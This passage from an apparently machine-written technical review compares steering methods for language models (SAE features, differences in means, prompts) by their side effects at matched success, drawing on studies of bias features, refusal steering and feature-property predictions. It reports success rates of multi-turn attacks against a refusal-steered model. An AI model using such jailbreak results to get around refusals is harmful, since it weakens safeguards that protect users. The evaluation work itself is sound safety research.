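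|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 1 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 60% | 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 80 | 85% | 12 | 60% | 9 |

Vector A is the better choice for getting weddings in 60% of texts, because it reaches that level at strength 40 with a loss of 4 points, while vector B needs strength 80 and has a loss of 9. When both are used at the same strength, vector B does less damage.

Dividing the damage by the success doesn't fully correct for strength either, because damage often grows faster than success. Vector A at strength 80 loses 0.14 points for each percentage point of success and vector B at strength 40 loses only 0.08, so B again looks less damaging, although A does less than half the damage when both reach 60% success. It is better to measure each method at many strengths and compare the resulting curves, which may cross. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested feature steering at a single strength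 and found that it severely damaged coherence and accuracy, but a weaker edit might have changed the behaviour with less damage.

### Steering features linked to social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. They tested every feature on two knowledge exams (MMLU and PubMedQA), the stereotype benchmark BBQ, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

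Exam accuracy stayed close to normal at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was roughly the same for all 29 features, but its limits are approximate because the researchers tried only nine strengths between −20 and 20. An example in the appendix shows the loss of quality at high strength. The researchers steered with a feature for awareness of gender bias and asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. At strength 5, the model completed the sentence and added a comment about women in nursing. At strength 12, it ignored the request and discussed the number of men who teach in elementary schools.

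Unwanted changes also appeared within the usable range, where exam scores fell only slightly. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. Other features worked better. One for multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% without lowering accuracy on BBQ.

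The change in answers about immigration may not be a fault of feature steering. The model may have learned from its training text that people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, found the same kind of spillover when they gave the model political views in a prompt. Switching from a prompt that generally supports abortion rights to one that generally opposes abortion raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35. With strongly worded versions of these prompts, the increases were 55 and 8 points.

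The strongly worded prompts were the closest match to the feature in intended effect. If the percentages reported for the feature are percentage points, the feature raised anti-abortion answers by 50 points, about as much as these prompts did, but with nearly three times the spillover. The milder prompts had more spillover than the feature but also a stronger intended effect. Two pairs of prompts are too few to show which method is more precise, but the results do show that spillover can occur without editing the activations.

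### Steering towards refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and found that fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens while the model refused one dangerous request. They tested some of these on 250 questions, chose the one that increased refusals most consistently, and then held its activity at 10 or 12, whatever the prompt.

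They compared this with a system prompt about safety and with attention steering, which makes some attention heads focus on that prompt.

| Phi-3 Mini, % | Unsteered | System prompt | Attention steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 67.7 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
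| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering with the refusal feature made the model much safer but much less useful. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the model had evidently become worse at answering the questions. On MMLU, for example, it chose answer C far more often than any other. The damage doesn't seem specific to refusal, since steering with a philosophy feature could cause even greater losses. Amplifying that feature led the model to write that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. When the researchers repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

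Two pairs of methods in the table have roughly equal success, so their side effects can be compared. For single harmful requests, the feature at 10 and attention steering had almost the same refusal rate, but the feature kept slightly more accuracy on both exams and refused fewer harmless requests. For attacks spread over several turns, the feature at 12 and the system prompt were similarly effective, but the feature roughly halved exam accuracy while the prompt left it intact. How a feature compares therefore depends heavily on the other method and on which kind of harmful request defines success.

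The experiment tested only one feature, from an early layer, and didn't compare it with a difference in means. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is uncertain about a prompt, which would leave most ordinary requests unchanged. This would limit the damage from any steering method, whether or not it uses features.

### Later comparisons

Luo and colleagues made the missing comparison for refusal on Gemma-2-9B-it. They computed the difference between the mean activation on prompts the model refused and the mean activation on harmful prompts it answered. They then ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions matched this difference vector and amplified the top ones. The table below gives the size of each edit relative to the typical length of an activation.

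| Method | Relative size of edit | Harmful requests answered | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 90.8% | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| SAE features | 0.24 | 17.3% | 51.3% | 63.3% |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 36.3% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Difference in means | 0.42 | 18.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

For edits of equal size, steering with the features prevented more harmful answers but did more damage to the model's other abilities. When both methods reduced harmful answers to about 18%, the model steered with the difference in means scored 16 points higher on GSM8K and 4.5 points higher on MMLU. The difference in means needed a larger edit to achieve that reduction, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its side effects.

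Luo and colleagues measured how far GSM8K scores fell when each method reduced harmful answers to 30% or less. Scores fell 3 points with the difference in means and 19 with the features. But the features reduced harmful answers to 17%, well below the target, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. When they steered in the opposite direction, to remove refusals, the ranking depended on whether they applied the difference in means at one layer or at all of them. They report this layer check only for removing refusals, so the result for adding them is less certain.

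Yang and colleagues tested far more methods, 23 in all, on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using up to 500 concepts. For each method with an adjustable strength, they plotted side effects against success. No method that edits activations expressed the concept more clearly than a prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. A vector might still do less damage than the prompt when the user wants only a mild effect.

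On the 2B model, some methods had nearly equal success, so their side effects can be compared. On English instructions, the prompt raised the concept rating by 0.96 out of 2 and RePS raised it by 0.92, but the rating for relevance to the instruction fell by only 0.11 with the prompt and by 0.48 with RePS. Two other output-trained methods, ReFT-r1 and a vector trained on likelihood alone, raised the concept rating by 0.68 and 0.71 and lowered relevance by 0.32 and 0.54, respectively. Methods that choose vectors by the output can therefore differ a lot in their side effects.

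The difference in means raised the concept rating by only 0.31 but lowered fluency by 0.26, compared with 0.17 for RePS. Yang and colleagues found more generally that learned edits gave better trade-offs than unoptimised vectors such as differences in means and single SAE features. This seems to conflict with the refusal results, where the difference in means did little damage. Refusal may have its own direction that overlaps unusually little with other concepts, while many of the 500 concepts come from descriptions of narrow SAE features.

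Measuring side effects on only one kind of prompt can also underestimate them. On Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, the difference in means expressed the concepts as strongly as on English prompts, but the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know in advance which features will steer cleanly. In June 2026, Duan tested whether a feature's ordinary properties predict its side effects. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short texts and measured two things: how many later features changed, and how consistent the effect on the output was. For the second, Duan used

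$$S_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta s_i,\ \overline{\Delta s}\big)$$

where $\Delta s_i$ is the change in the logits on text $i$ and $\overline{\Delta s}$ is the average change over all $n$ texts. The score is 1 if the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction.

The predictors need no steering and fall into four groups:

- Decoder geometry includes the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors and its crowding, which is how closely its decoder direction resembles those of other features.
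- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- Co-activation describes which other features tend to be active at the same time.
- The direct effect on logits is the change that the decoder direction would cause if it went straight to the output.

Crowding should matter because a direction that resembles many others is likely to affect the later features that respond to those others. Duan fitted a linear regression to some of the features and tested its predictions on the rest. The correlations below are between predicted and measured ranks, for a regression that used all the predictors except those for activation strength.

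| | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for consistency | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Correlation for number of later features changed | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Best single predictor of a side effect | Crowding | Direct effect on logits | Encoder length | Direct effect on logits |

These predictions were much better than those from a feature's frequency alone. But the correlations in the second row may partly reflect how strongly each feature affects the output. A feature with a large effect on the output usually changes more of the other features too, even if it is no less precise. Duan used the same multiplier for every feature, so longer decoder vectors also produced larger edits. In Llama, decoder length had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect.

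A second test deals with this problem better. Duan used the regression to pick groups of features predicted to be clean or messy, matched the groups on predicted effect size, and steered with them on new texts. In Llama, steering with the clean group changed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect on the logits than steering with the messy group. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma, with no reliable difference in Pythia. Consistency improved only in GPT-2 and Pythia. With a Llama dictionary four times as large, the benefit shifted from fewer changes in other features to greater consistency, so a user would have to fit and check the predictions again for each dictionary.

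The edits were also very weak. On Gemma, Duan added each decoder direction once with a multiplier of 1, while the best SAE-TS and FGAA vectors for the same layer needed strengths of around 80 to 100 at every token. In GPT-2, doubling the multiplier weakened the advantage in side effects. The predictions could still save work by ruling out some features before a full test. For a vector that isn't a decoder direction, such as one from SAE-TS, a researcher could compute the crowding and the direct effect on logits, but the vector has no firing frequency or co-activation to measure.

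### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to compare a feature objective, an output objective with a KL penalty, and a difference in means at equal success. Luo and colleagues come closest to matching methods on success, but they amplified existing features rather than optimising a vector to limit its effects on features. Yang and colleagues measured complete trade-off curves, but they tested no feature objective, and their output-trained vectors had no KL penalty on neutral prompts. There is therefore little direct evidence for or against the claim that targeting features reduces side effects.

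A fair test would use one chat model and add every vector at the same layer and tokens. All methods would use the same example texts and the same number of tuning runs. The difference in means should use activations from just before the behaviour begins, since these work much better than activations from finished answers. A prompt and a random vector would serve as controls.

A comparison should test the feature objective and the output objective, each with and without its penalty. Otherwise, a good result for SAE-TS could come from its choice of target or its general bias correction. If adding the feature penalty reduced damage at the same level of success, that would be direct evidence for the feature view. The penalised version of SAE-TS could use a regularised pseudoinverse.

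Researchers would then adjust each vector's strength on separate prompts to reach success rates of, for example, 40%, 60% and 80%. They should count only readable answers as successes. If a method can't reach one of these rates for a concept, they should report that as a failure instead of dropping the concept.

The measures of damage must not favour one objective over another. A feature objective will do well on the features it penalises, and a KL penalty will do well on prompts like those used in training. The test should therefore include reasoning problems, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and kinds of prompt that were not used to train any of the methods. Features from a second SAE could show internal changes, but the methods should be judged by the model's behaviour.

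The test would also have to be large enough to detect small differences. Suppose two vectors have the same true accuracy, and on 10% of 1,000 questions one of them leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1000}} = 0.01$$

or one percentage point, so a real difference of two points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the error to half a point would take 4,000 questions. The experiment would also need many target behaviours, because a method that steers cleanly towards weddings may do much more damage when the target is refusal.
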